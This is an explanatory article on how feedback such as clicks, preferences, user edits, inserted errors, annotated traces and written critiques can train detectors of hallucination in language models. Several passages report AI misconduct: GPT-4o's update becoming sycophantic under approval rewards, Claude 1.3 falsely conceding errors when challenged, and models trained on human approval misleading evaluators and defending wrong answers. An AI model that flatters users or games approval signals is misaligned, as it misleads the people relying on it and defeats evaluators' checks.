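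The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the thumbs data. Its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

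OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the new reward. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company's standard evaluations looked good but did not measure sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' signals were positive. The episode concerned flattery more than factual errors, and OpenAI gives no accuracy figures. The episode is still a reason not to test a model with the same kind of approval that helped train it.

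OpenAI also says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The problem need not be a falsehood. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 per cent of 100,000 answers are false. Users notice one falsehood in five and click thumbs-down on 5 per cent of those they notice. They also click it on 1 per cent of all answers for unrelated reasons, such as a refusal or an unwelcome tone. The true answers then receive 900 thumbs-downs and the false ones 200. A thumbs-down raises the chance that an answer is false from 10 to 18 per cent, but 98 per cent of the false answers never receive one. If users noticed none of the falsehoods, a thumbs-down would not change the 10 per cent chance that an answer is false.

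Other signals are even harder to interpret. Users may repeat a question because they doubt the first answer or want a shorter one, and they may leave because they have given up or got what they needed. A user who believes a false answer, such as that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921, will leave as satisfied as one who reads the correct year, 1911.

An objection such as "wasn't it 1911?" gives a detector more information, because it identifies a particular statement. But the model's agreement with the objection doesn't confirm that the user was right. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, Claude 1.3, an early model, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 per cent of questions when users questioned its answers.

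### Getting people to compare on accuracy

Telling annotators to judge only accuracy can change what they try to judge, but it doesn't give them the time or knowledge they need to judge it. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators this instruction, paid them for correct answers and supplied the source, yet the evaluators were still wrong on more than 40 per cent of the questions even before the extra training. Hosking and colleagues asked crowd-workers a separate question about factual errors, but the workers marked more of these errors in texts that answered a different prompt, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

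People probably judge answers much better when they have more time. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' test came from groups of three to five people who read the same passages without a time limit. But better judgements do not stay reliable once a model is trained against them. The task-specific reward model imitated evaluators who had no time limit, and training against it still produced wrong answers that misled people with limited time.

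Instructions can also help a preference model. When Sharma and colleagues began the conversation with an explicit request for truthful answers, the Claude 2 preference model selected fewer sycophantic ones. Without this request, it chose a sycophantic answer about 75 per cent of the time when selecting from 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. A model that always preferred truthful answers would have done so about 25 per cent of the time, because in those cases almost no truthful answers were available.

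Experts give more consistent preferences. *SciArena* (2025) collected 20,832 votes on answers about scientific literature from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training. On a sample of 400 pairs, a second expert from a similar field made the same choice 82 per cent of the time. The original experts, judging the pairs again at least two weeks later, repeated their choice 94 per cent of the time. In Search Arena, experts agreed with the original users on 68 per cent of untied pairs. Expertise may not explain the whole difference, because the two projects used different questions and SciArena removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points. Experts can also agree because they share a taste for the same kind of answer, and neither project measured how often the preferred answer was true.

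People can compare texts well when they can see the difference between them. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers produced texts at several intended levels of quality and asked people to judge them, either by comparing them or by scoring each one against a list of criteria. The order recovered from comparisons had a correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for the order from scores. The texts differed in general quality, not in truth alone, so the result does not show that people can pick the true answer when they cannot see the difference. The researchers also rewrote the weaker text in 300 pairs to reverse which one was longer, then asked people to compare the pairs again. A developer can do the same to check whether length is deciding the choice.

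Comparing single claims takes this further. "She won it in 1911" and "she won it in 1921" differ only in the date, so neither is more polished. In the calculation above, this moves a comparison from the first row to the second and raises the chance of a correct choice from 43 to 63 per cent, with no change in what people notice. Also raising the noticing rate to 59 per cent, for example by giving annotators a source and enough time, would raise that chance to 72 per cent. These gains follow from the invented points, and none of the experiments described here tested them.

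Another option is to have independent judges check each pair after collection. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, tried this with 8,386 pairs of answers about images, where a hallucination is something the image does not show. The judges were two language models, and a pair passed if either approved it. They rejected 568 pairs under plain instructions and 1,254 when the instructions included two worked examples, so the number rejected depended heavily on the instructions.

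The measured gain was small. Training an image model on the unchecked pairs cut its rate of invented objects from 53.0 to 37.7 per cent. Training on checked and repaired pairs brought the rate to 36.0 per cent with the plain instructions and 40.3 per cent with the worked examples. The difference may have nothing to do with validation, because the team changed the training method along with the pairs and reports neither repeated runs nor a human check of the judges' decisions.

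The more carefully people check which of two answers is more accurate, the closer they come to labelling each one true or false. For example, an annotator who looks up a date to choose between 1911 and 1921 learns that 1911 is right and 1921 is wrong, and could record both labels with hardly any more effort than a preference.

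## What does a correction tell a detector beyond a verdict of false?

When an annotator changes "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921" to "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911", a detector can infer that the original is false and the replacement is true. It can also infer where the error was and how small a change was enough to fix it. Each of these inferences can be wrong for a different reason.

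### What one edit can show

| What the edit may give | In the example | When the inference fails |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement | "She won it in 1921" | The editor changed the style, or "corrected" something true |
| A true statement | "She won it in 1911" | The editor knew that the old date was wrong and guessed the new one |
| The place of the error | The date | The editor rewrote the whole sentence, or a different change would also mend it |
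| The smallest repair | One date for another | The editor chose a convenient truth, not the nearest one |

Edits for style can be very common. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play a user with hidden style preferences, such as bullet points in summaries of Wikipedia pages and emojis in summaries of research papers, and edit each draft to suit them. A detector that treated every edited draft as false would learn to judge truth by this user's style preferences, for example by labeling summaries false because they lacked bullet points.

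Even when an editor cares only about facts, it can be unclear which part of a sentence is wrong. "Marie Curie won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" becomes true if the editor changes the year to 1911, but also if they change the name to Frederick Soddy. One mistaken belief can also cause several errors. In "She won it in 1921, eighteen years after her physics prize", correcting the year to 1911 leaves "eighteen" wrong, because she won the physics prize in 1903, eight years earlier. *ZINA* (2025), which trains a system to detect and edit errors in image descriptions, therefore records which errors depend on each other.

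Unedited text gives little evidence of truth, because the user may not have read it. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 sentences are false. Users fix 30 of the false ones and restyle a tenth of the other 970 sentences without checking their facts. Of the 127 sentences they edit, 37 were originally false, so an edit raises the chance that the original was false from 10 to 29 per cent. Of the 873 unedited sentences, 63 are false, so the lack of an edit lowers that chance only from 10 to 7 per cent.

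### When one correction replaces many verdicts

The replacement text in a correction often adds nothing for detection in the limit. If every false output eventually receives an accurate correction, the detector can treat each correction as a complaint that the output is false, and these complaints alone are enough. The replacement matters when the detector has to learn quickly or when we need to be certain that it has finished learning.

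Suppose a detector has only the information that Curie won the chemistry prize in exactly one of the 100 years from 1901 to 2000. A verdict of "false" on 1921 leaves 99 possible years. Finding the right one by asking about one year at a time could take 99 questions, including the one about 1921. A correction to 1911 identifies the right year and rules out all the others. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result that when exactly one of n items is true, finding it can take n − 1 yes/no questions but only one true example. The saving depends on having the information in advance that only one year can be right. Without it, the correction provides just two labels, "false" for 1921 and "true" for 1911.

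Learning theorists study corrections as a form of query. Unlike a membership query, which returns only yes or no, a correction query also returns a correct string when the answer is no. In one version, the learner submits the beginning of a string and receives an ending that makes it correct. For example, a learner that submits "She won it in 19" might receive "11".

Knowing where an error is can help even without a replacement for the wrong part. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) uses the fact that many programs that read structured input show where an invalid input went wrong, so a learner can tell whether the input so far could still be completed correctly. The paper's algorithm needs fewer queries than L*, Dana Angluin's classic method, unless every invalid string can be extended into a valid one. In that case, knowing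 that an invalid string could still be completed adds no information.

In ordinary prose, later words can rescue an earlier error. If "She won it in 1921" is false, the sentence can still become true by continuing "or so one encyclopaedia wrongly claims". The idea that nothing can rescue a text after its first error therefore suits code and data files better than biographies.

### Why the nearest correction tells more

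Mansouri and colleagues study contrastive queries, in which the learner submits an item and receives its label together with another item that has the opposite label. In their main model, the second item is the nearest one with the opposite label, under a distance measure the learner knows. The learner can then infer that every nearer item shares the submitted item's label.

Take the statement "By the end of year Y, Curie had won the chemistry prize", again with 100 possible award years. It is false for years before 1911 and true from 1911 on. A learner who gets only yes/no answers needs up to seven questions to find the award year, since each answer halves the range. If the learner asks about 1900 and is given the nearest year that makes the statement true, the reply is 1911 and one question is enough. If the reply can be any year that makes the statement true, such as 1950, 50 possible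 award years remain and the learner may need six more questions.

Corrections also save questions when the rule is more complicated. Suppose a form with 20 boxes is valid as long as certain boxes are ticked, and extra ticks do no harm. A learner may need 20 yes/no questions to find the required boxes. But if the correction is the nearest valid form, a learner who submits an empty form gets back one with exactly the required boxes ticked, and so learns the whole rule from one reply.

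Mansouri and colleagues remove this advantage by adding one more box to the form, which reverses every verdict. The nearest form with the opposite verdict is then the same form with that box changed, so the learner needs 20 questions again. The word "not" has the same effect in a sentence. The smallest repair to "she won it in 1921" is arguably "she did not win it in 1921", which gives the detector no information beyond the verdict. A useful correction has to keep the structure of the statement and replace the wrong detail.

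Mansouri and colleagues prove that if all other items count as equally near to the queried one, contrastive queries save at most two queries compared with ordinary membership queries plus the ability to request an arbitrary true or false example.

All these savings require the learner to know how the person chooses a correction. Someone who remembers only that Curie had the prize by 1950 might give 1950 as the correction, which is true. A learner that takes this to be the nearest correct year will conclude that she won in 1950 and reject every true statement that she had the prize by a year from 1911 to 1949. Reading too much into a true correction can therefore do as much harm as a false label. With real editors, it is safer to use only the two verdicts unless they were told to make the smallest factual change.

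### Knowing when to stop

Contrastive queries can also let a learner be certain of its answer where membership queries cannot. *Learning Shuffle Ideals with Membership Queries and Contrastive Examples* (Mousawi, San Pietro and Zilles, 2026) gives a simple example. The learner has to identify which strings are correct. One candidate set is empty, and each of the others contains all strings with at least n letters, for some n. If the empty set is the right one, every membership query gets the answer no, and the learner eventually has to announce that no string is correct without being certain. If its longest query had 50 letters, it would have received the same answers if every string of 51 letters or more were correct.

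To find the minimum length of a correct string, a learner with contrastive queries first queries the empty string. If that is incorrect, the learner receives a correct string or is told that none exists. If the correct string has 1,000 letters, the minimum length is at most 1,000, and the learner can find it with about ten more queries by repeatedly halving the range. If the distance measure puts differences in length first, the returned string already has the minimum length, so no more queries are needed.

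Every detector given only correct examples fails on the mirror image of this list, which consists of {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, ... and the set of all positive integers. A learner can identify the real set with one contrastive query about the number 1, which is true in every candidate. If the nearest falsehood is 11, the real set is {1, ..., 10}, and if there is no falsehood, every number is true. Correction queries don't give the same certainty, because they return nothing extra for a true statement. If all the numbers are true, the learner never receives a correction and cannot rule out a larger number being false. Real corrections have the same limitation, since people rarely respond to a true sentence by supplying the nearest false one.

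These results concern a learner that must stop and name the real set. With unlimited membership queries, a learner can already identify the real set in the limit for every list of candidates, so contrastive queries add speed and certainty. Once a learner has named the real set for certain, a detector can judge any statement by checking whether it is in that set. Showing that a model never hallucinates may still require an endless search through its possible outputs.

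Even contrastive queries fail on some simple-looking rules. Mousawi and colleagues consider sets of words defined by patterns. A word belongs to the set if it contains the letters of at least one pattern in order, with gaps allowed, so "abcde" fits the pattern "ace". If a set may have either one or two patterns, no learner can always identify it, whether distance means the number of letter edits or puts length first. Suppose one pattern is the single letter "a". The nearest opposite to any short word then involves adding or removing an "a". A second pattern of a hundred b's never affects the replies, so the learner can't tell whether it exists. A correction gives little information about errors far from the statement it corrects.

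The task becomes manageable when all the patterns have the same length. With a distance that compares length first and then dictionary order, the number of queries a learner needs grows at most quadratically with the number of patterns. It is not known whether a polynomial number of membership queries would also be enough.

### Better answers that may still be false

Outside these idealised games, people often improve an answer without making it fully correct. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) introduced coactive learning, in which the system gives an answer and the user returns a somewhat better one. Suppose the correct date is 1911, and an answer is more useful the closer it is to that date. The system answers 1931, and the user changes this to 1921, which is half as far from the correct date but still false.

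The theory calls the share of the gap that the user closes α, which is 0.5 here. It measures the system by its regret, the difference in usefulness between the best possible answer and the one it gave. The learning rule, called the preference perceptron, describes each answer by a list of numbers and scores it with a weighted sum. It presents the answer with the highest score. When the user returns a better version, it adds that version's numbers to the weights and subtracts those of its own answer. After T rounds, the average regret is at most

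2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T) + (ξ₁ + ... + ξ_T) / (αT)

Each answer is represented as a vector, and R is the maximum length of that vector. w\* is the vector of weights that describes what the user really wants, and ‖w\*‖ is its length. Each ξ is the amount by which an edit fell short of closing the share α of the gap. If R and ‖w\*‖ are 1, α is 0.5, and no edit falls short, the bound is 0.4 after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000.

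Because the system always presents the answer with the highest current score, corrections cannot keep pushing the weights in the same direction, and the weight vector's length is at most 2R√T. Each correction increases the inner product of the weights with w\* by exactly the usefulness the user gained. The total gain therefore cannot exceed 2R‖w\*‖√T, and dividing by αT gives the first part of the bound. Shivaswamy and Joachims show that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general, even if users always return the best answer.

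This guarantees better answers but not detection, because the feedback, like other comparisons, does not set a cut-off between true and false answers. If every answer the system can give is false, it can still have zero regret by giving the least bad one.

Users can supply a correction without typing anything, through what they click. Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students searching the web and built an "improved" list of results by moving the ones each student had clicked to the top. By separate relevance ratings, the new list was better for about 60 per cent of queries and worse for about 10 per cent. Clicks may be less informative about hallucinations, because readers can usually see whether a search result is relevant once they open it, but can't tell that a date is false just by reading it.

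### Learning from the edits users make anyway

People who use a model to draft emails or code edit its drafts for their own purposes, so the edits cost a developer almost nothing to collect. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analyse how a model can learn from such records. Their main assumption, the balance equation, compares how often users change draft y into y′ with how often they would change y′ into y:

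P(y → y′) / P(y′ → y) = π\*(y′) / π\*(y)

Here π\* is the chance that an ideal model would write each version. If the ideal model writes "1911" nine times as often as "1921", a user who sees "1921" is nine times as likely to change it to "1911" as a user who sees "1911" is to change it to "1921". Misra and colleagues show that pairs of drafts and edits then follow the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. They also assume that users have some minimum chance, γ, of turning any draft directly into the best response.

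This analysis defines the ideal model as the one whose drafts need the least editing, with a penalty for departing too far from the original model. A false date that no user changes therefore counts as perfect. Any theoretical guarantee of truth depends on users noticing and fixing falsehoods.

The simplest of the three ways a developer can use the records is to train the model to write the edited texts. This works well if users fix everything, but in the analysis, up to 1 − γ of the original gap from the ideal can remain after editing. That is up to 20 per cent if γ is 0.8 and 90 per cent if γ is 0.1, and collecting more edits of the same kind does not reduce it.

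Treating each edited text as preferred to its draft avoids this problem, because the preference holds even when the edit only partly improves the draft. However, this method needs more examples when the drafts cover too little of the range of answers the model might learn to give. The remaining option is to predict how much users will edit a draft and train the model to reduce that amount. The guarantee for this option holds without the balance equation, but the original model must sometimes produce drafts like the ideal ones, and the amount of editing must be simple enough to learn to predict.

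Misra and colleagues tested demonstrations and preferences with a language model as the simulated user, based on the stylistic tastes from Gao and colleagues. They trained on 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. One version of the user applied every relevant taste when editing the training drafts, and another applied only some of them. The table shows how much editing a thorough user then had to do, relative to the length of the draft:

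| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, demonstrations helped much less when the edits were partial. Preferences were more useful with partial edits, but made summaries worse than no training when the edits were thorough. These figures don't measure truth, because the simulated user edited for style.

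The theory guarantees that all three methods reduce editing, but not that any of them detects hallucinations. The cost method comes closest to a detector because it scores each draft separately, and a score of zero means that users leave the draft unchanged. Scores from comparisons have no such zero point. But the cost measures how much text changes, so replacing 1921 with 1911 counts as one word, while turning a correct paragraph into bullet points may count as dozens. Misra and colleagues did not run this method because it was hard to implement.

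### Training detectors on inserted errors

Training a detector to mark errors requires many examples with the errors already marked. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) notes that natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to annotate. Researchers therefore often make corrections in reverse, by inserting an error into a correct answer. They then know the true version, the false version and the exact place of the error without further annotation. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) traces this approach to Zhou and colleagues, who in 2021 corrupted sentences to train detectors that judge individual words. In 2024, FAVA inserted errors from a detailed list of types.

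In *Beyond Document Grounding*, one of the largest recent efforts, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) created 74,285 examples from code, software tool output, research papers and other documents, and inserted errors in half of them. They define a hallucination as anything that the user's request and the supplied material do not support. To insert an error, a language model proposes a passage to replace and a false replacement, and a program makes the substitution. If the model changes the name of a real function to `set_active_device`, the label marks only the invented name, not the correct code around it.

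The program rejects a proposal if the original passage occurs more than once, if the edit is too broad, or if the supposedly invented name already appears in the material. About half the proposals for code pass these checks. Kovács and colleagues also reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set, using another model to flag possible problems. They removed 23 examples, tightened the boundaries of 235 marks and relabelled five examples from false to clean.

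A small detector based on Qwen3.5-2B, trained on the new examples and two existing collections, reached an F1 of 0.689 for marking the right characters across the whole test set. On code it scored 0.60, compared with 0.17 for an earlier detector and at most 0.22 for large language models without special training. Part of this advantage may come from training on code errors produced by the same procedure as those in the test set. The detector also did well on RAGTruth, a human-annotated collection, with an F1 of 0.818 for judging whole answers. But its training data included other examples from RAGTruth, so this score does not show that inserted errors alone prepare a detector for natural ones.

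Inserted errors can leave clues unrelated to truth. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) found such clues while building the data set for *ToolHACE*, which covers answers based on the output of software tools. In one type of error, 99 per cent of the examples ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like", and two other types could be recognised by answer length. A detector could have scored well on these types without comparing any answer with its source.

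To prevent answer length from revealing the label, Ivanov and colleagues left each answer unchanged and edited the source to make the answer correct. The same method works for a summary of an encyclopaedia entry. "She won it in 1921" is unfaithful to an entry that gives 1911, but becomes faithful if someone changes the entry to 1921. Because the same words now appear with both labels, a detector has to use the source to tell them apart. The method works only for faithfulness, because editing a source can't make a false statement about the world true.

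Ten people then checked 500 examples and agreed with the labels in 90 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the type. Detectors trained on other hallucination data did poorly on this collection, but training on examples of the same kind substantially narrowed the gap.

It is unclear how well inserted errors represent natural ones. *Fact over Fiction* cites Guerreiro and colleagues, who argue that artificial translation errors differ fundamentally from those that translation systems make. *HAD* (2025), whose models detect, locate and correct hallucinations, states that its artificial data cannot capture the full variety of natural cases and that each text contains only one marked error. *FRED* (2025), which covers financial text, describes systematic mistakes during insertion as inevitable and uses several models to vary them.

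The share of false examples in the data can also differ from the share in normal use. Half the answers in Kovács and colleagues' new data contain errors. If errors are rarer in normal use, a cut-off chosen on such data will flag too many true answers. The developer still needs labels from normal use, or at least the error rate there, to choose a sensible cut-off.

Other recent work uses corrections to improve the model that produces the errors. In *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026) had an image-describing model rewrite its own faulty descriptions, then trained it to prefer the rewritten versions. After training on 5,200 pairs, the share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 51.4 to 12.2 per cent. But the share of real objects that the model mentioned also fell, from 50.5 to 40.8 per cent, so some of the gain may come from describing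 less. The method requires several existing detectors to find the errors before the model can correct them, and it does not produce a new one.

Language models can also use examples of mistakes without being trained on them. In *No Need for Explanations* (2025), models given examples of mistakes in their prompts, without explanations, had an average F1 5.6 per cent higher when labelling answers than models instructed to reason step by step.

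### What a correction costs

Gao et al. and Misra et al. measure a user's effort by the number of words or parts of words that change, which is a poor guide to how long a factual correction takes. Changing one digit of a date may require searching several sources, while deleting a whole paragraph takes a second.

How much longer a correction takes than a true/false label depends on how the annotator found the error. An annotator who caught a wrong date by looking up the right one can add the correction in a moment, but one who knew only that the date was wrong has to do a separate search. A sensible rule would be for annotators to always give a verdict and add a correction only if they already know it.

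Users' existing edits can also help experts find false sentences with less labelling. In the invented example of 1,000 sentences, an expert who checked all 127 edited ones would find 37 false originals, compared with about 13 in a random sample of the same size. The expert would also have a suspected error and a proposed replacement to start from. But 63 false sentences would remain among the unedited ones, and the developer could estimate that number only from labels on a sample of the unedited sentences.

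## Can explanations of true statements replace false examples?

People can explain a true statement without having to find a false one, as a correction would require, and they already do so in code comments and proofs. Correct examples alone never rule out a candidate that contains all of K, the set of true statements, and some falsehoods. Several results from 2026 show that the right annotation on the true statements can rule out such a candidate.

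### The steps of a machine

*Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace* (Peng, Saberi and Velegkas, 2026) assumes that a machine recognises the true strings and that each correct example comes with a record of the machine's steps. If the records contain no errors, a learner can identify every set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can recognise. Without the records, this is impossible even for the regular languages.

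A small example shows how such a record helps. Suppose the true strings are the multiples of 3, and the machine reads a number digit by digit, keeping only the remainder after division by 3. For 27, the record contains the remainders 0 (before the first digit), 2 and 0. The learner can read off two of the machine's rules: the digit 2 changes remainder 0 to 2, and the digit 7 changes remainder 2 to 0. There are only 30 rules, and each occurs in the record of some multiple of 3. Once the learner has seen them all, it can run the machine on 13 and get remainder 1. No correct example ends with that remainder, so the learner rejects 13 without having seen any false numbers.

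For a Turing machine, though, the record includes the contents of the memory at every step, so it can be much longer than the string. It is also hard to say what machine would produce the facts about Marie Curie.

### A count at every step

*Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, by Moses Charikar, Jon Kleinberg and Chirag Pabbaraju, uses annotations that don't depend on a machine. Each annotation puts a mark, called a colour, on every prefix of a true string, from the empty prefix to the whole string. If the strings use k different symbols, k + 1 colours are enough to make every countable list of candidates identifiable from correct examples.

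The colour is a count. At each prefix, the annotator counts the symbols that could come next in some true string, and adds 1 if the prefix is already a true string. Suppose the strings are the years in which Curie won the chemistry prize. In one candidate the only such year is 1911, and in the other she also won it in 1921. The colours on the string 1911 are then:

| | Empty prefix | 1 | 19 | 191 | 1911 |
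|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1911 is true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1911 and 1921 are both true | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the colour after "19" is 1, only one digit can follow, so 1921 is false. The learner finds this out from a true example, but the annotator had to know that 1921 was false to assign that colour.

The same thing happens whenever one candidate A lies inside another candidate B. No count under A can exceed the count at the same point under B, because B allows everything that A allows. Let s be a string that is in B but not in A. If some longer string in A begins with s, the count at s is higher under B, where s is already true. If no string in A begins with s, consider the longest prefix of s that does begin a string in A. The next symbol of s is possible under B but not under A, so the count at that prefix is higher under B. In both cases, some string in A has different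 colours under the two candidates. If A is real, that string eventually appears and rules B out.

Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju also give the exact condition for any choice of colours. Every candidate L must have a finite tell-tale set, and every smaller candidate inside L must either lack a member of that set or contain a string whose colours differ from its colours in L. Angluin's condition allows only the first option, so colours are needed only where tell-tale sets fail. The counting colours always provide this difference and therefore allow identification on every countable list, as a fully labelled stream does in Gold's theorem, which *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) recounts.

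None of these papers proves anything about hallucination detectors, but the reduction of Karbasi and colleagues applies here, as it did for pairs. With suitable colours, a detector can therefore succeed on every countable list without any false examples. The reverse reduction also applies, so colours that do not allow identification do not allow detection either.

### What the colours give away

The simplest case is the list {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, ... together with the set of all positive integers. Every detector fails on this case if it receives only correct examples. Suppose the annotator colours every true number green if the real set is finite and blue if it is infinite. Given green numbers, a learner outputs the set that ends at the largest number so far. Given blue numbers, it outputs the set of all positive integers. If a model can output every positive integer, the detector needs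 only one example, because green means the model hallucinates and blue means it does not.

This works because the annotator has told the detector the answer. The same trick works whenever a list splits into several parts and a learner could identify K within each part. One colour per part is enough, because the annotator only uses the colour to show which part K is in.

The counting colours are less blatant, since they depend only on the real set and not on its rivals, but on this list they still come close to a false label. If each number is written as a row of strokes, there is one symbol and there are two colours. When K is {1, ..., 10}, every number up to 9 ends in colour 2, because adding a stroke gives another true number, and 10 ends in colour 1. For a learner that knows the list, colour 1 on 10 gives the same information as the label "false" on 11.

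A still simpler scheme from the same paper includes explicit false labels. The annotator marks whether each prefix of a true statement is itself true. The sentence "She won it in 1921, or so one encyclopaedia wrongly claims" is true, but the prefix "She won it in 1921" is marked "no". These marks are enough for identification if every false string can be extended into a true one. They can fail when every prefix of a true string is also true, because then every mark is "yes".

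### Fewer colours and wrong colours

If all the candidates are infinite regular languages, two colours per symbol are enough, however many symbols there are. *Globally Consistent Coloring Schemes for Language Identification* (Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju, 2026) later showed that one of two colours per string is enough for any countable list of infinite candidates. If the list also includes finite candidates, three colours are enough.

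For each pair of candidates in which one contains the other, the method picks a new string from the smaller candidate and colours it red there and blue in the larger one. Suppose the candidates are the set of all positive integers, the set of all except 1, the set of all except 2, and so on. If the false number is n, the annotator can colour n + 1 red and everything else blue. If nothing is false, everything is blue. The learner names the set of all positive integers until it sees a red number. A red 4 then means that 3 is false, so the annotator has marked 3 as false by colouring a different number.

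Whoever assigns these colours needs to know the rival candidates. Charikar and colleagues prove that one can also fix the colours of every infinite set in advance, so that they work in any countable list that includes the set. But the proof gives no way of computing these colours, and the paper shows that no explicit rule with a fixed number of colours per string could produce them. "Explicit" here is a technical term that covers essentially any rule someone could write down. The counting colours do follow an explicit rule, but they require a mark on every symbol.

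A single wrong colour can defeat the schemes that use the fewest colours. If the opponent may turn the one red number blue, the learner has only correct examples, which are not enough to identify K on this list. Colouring every symbol makes it possible to tolerate some errors. Suppose each trace may contain up to ℓ wrong colours, and the learner knows ℓ. The learner can still succeed if the two traces of some string differ in more than 2ℓ places, a margin much like the one needed for wrong pairs. The original paper achieves this with colours that count possible continuations up to 2ℓ + 1 symbols ahead, provided the smaller candidate contains a string of at least 2ℓ symbols. This requires up to 8k^(2ℓ+1) colours for an alphabet of k ≥ 2 symbols. For 26 letters and one error per trace, that is 140,608 colours instead of 27. Peng and colleagues also analyse incomplete and corrupted machine records,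 and obtain three-way results on how much error still allows identification.

### Would ordinary explanations do?

By the exact condition, explanations make a difference only if some of them would have been worded differently if a false statement had also been true. For example, "The list of chemistry laureates has Curie under 1911" would read the same if she had also won in 1921. Adding "and under no other year" would rule out every other year at once, but most people have no reason to add it.

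Explanations that show a general rule are more promising. A worked division showing why 27 is a multiple of 3 uses steps that also apply to 13, so enough such explanations teach a learner to reject numbers it has not seen. Comments in code and steps in a proof can also show general rules. A citation for an isolated fact usually does not. For example, evidence that Curie was born in Warsaw does not help determine when she won a prize.

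The learner must also know how each candidate would be annotated. *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* notes that running its algorithm requires access to the colours of every candidate. With prose, this would mean knowing what the annotator would have written in every possible world. The theorem applies only when the learner can tell, for example, whether an explanation doesn't mention a second prize because there was none or because the writer didn't think of it.

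A model's own reasoning is an even worse fit for the theorems, in which the real set of true statements determines the trace. A model that has learned the wrong year will give reasons for that year, and the models that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval became better at defending wrong answers. The theorems establish that some annotation could replace false examples, but they give little reason to expect that the explanations people and models already write could do so.

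### A critique instead of a score

People also explain what is wrong with an answer. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that gives an answer in each round and receives a written comment on it. Each answer also has a score between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. A hypothesis is a description of the task that determines every answer's score and the comments it receives.

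The theory assumes that the learner can work out any answer's score under a given hypothesis and has a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a hypothesis is consistent with a comment. If the learner answers "1921" and the comment is "more than five years too late", the verifier rules out 1916 and every later year but does not confirm any earlier year. Comments may be noisy, as long as no other hypothesis fits them better on average than the true one. This condition fails if the critic firmly believes in the wrong year.

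How fast the learner can improve depends on the transfer eluder dimension. Roughly, this is the length of the longest sequence of answers in which each answer's score is still uncertain after the comments on all the earlier ones. A score is uncertain if two hypotheses both fit those comments but give the answer clearly different scores. The sequence is shorter when each comment reveals more about the scores of other answers.

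Xu and colleagues calculate the dimension for a solution with L steps and S options at each step, where the score is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. A year is a small example in which the four digits are the steps and each has ten options. The last column below is a direct count of the wrong answers a systematic learner might give before reaching the right year.

| Comment on "1921" | Dimension grows in proportion to | Wrong answers at most |
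|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | S^L | 9,999 |
| "The third digit is the first mistake" | S × L | 36 |
| "The third digit should be 1" | L | 4 |
| "The answer is 1911" | Constant | 1 |

The exponential drop from 9,999 to 36, which makes critiques look so attractive, comes from comparing them with a single verdict on the whole answer. "The third digit is the first mistake" carries the same information as three true/false labels, "true" on the first two digits and "false" on the third. An expert who labels each claim in a biography separately already provides this information, so a critique that only locates errors saves little by comparison.

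More generally, Xu and colleagues prove that comments can't make the dimension larger than it would be with scores, provided the verifier can tell apart any hypotheses that differ in their scores. Preferences don't meet this condition, because knowing which of two answers is better doesn't determine either answer's score.

Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps the hypotheses that fit the comments so far. If these all agree on a best answer, it gives that answer. Otherwise it tries the answer with the highest score that any remaining hypothesis allows. Its total regret after T rounds grows no faster than

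T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d

apart from constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Here d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is the number of hypotheses once near-duplicates count as one. The average regret per round therefore shrinks like 1/T^(1/4), and halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds. If the verifier's penalty is a squared error, the rate improves and four times as many are enough.

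As with coactive learning, a learner can have low regret without being able to detect hallucinations. After receiving the comment "the answer is 1911", it can repeat 1911 forever with no further regret and never learn whether 1921 is false. Xu and colleagues mention a similar case as a weakness of their measure. If comments reveal the best answer and nothing about the others, the dimension can be infinite even though the task is easy. The task would not be easy for a detector, because it has to learn the scores of the other answers.

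In the HELiX experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed hypotheses that fitted the feedback, so it also did the verifier's work. HELiX scored higher than a method that followed a single line of reasoning on two games, Battleship and Minesweeper. The rules of both games determine what the feedback means, which makes the verifier's job easier than it would be with a critique of a biography.

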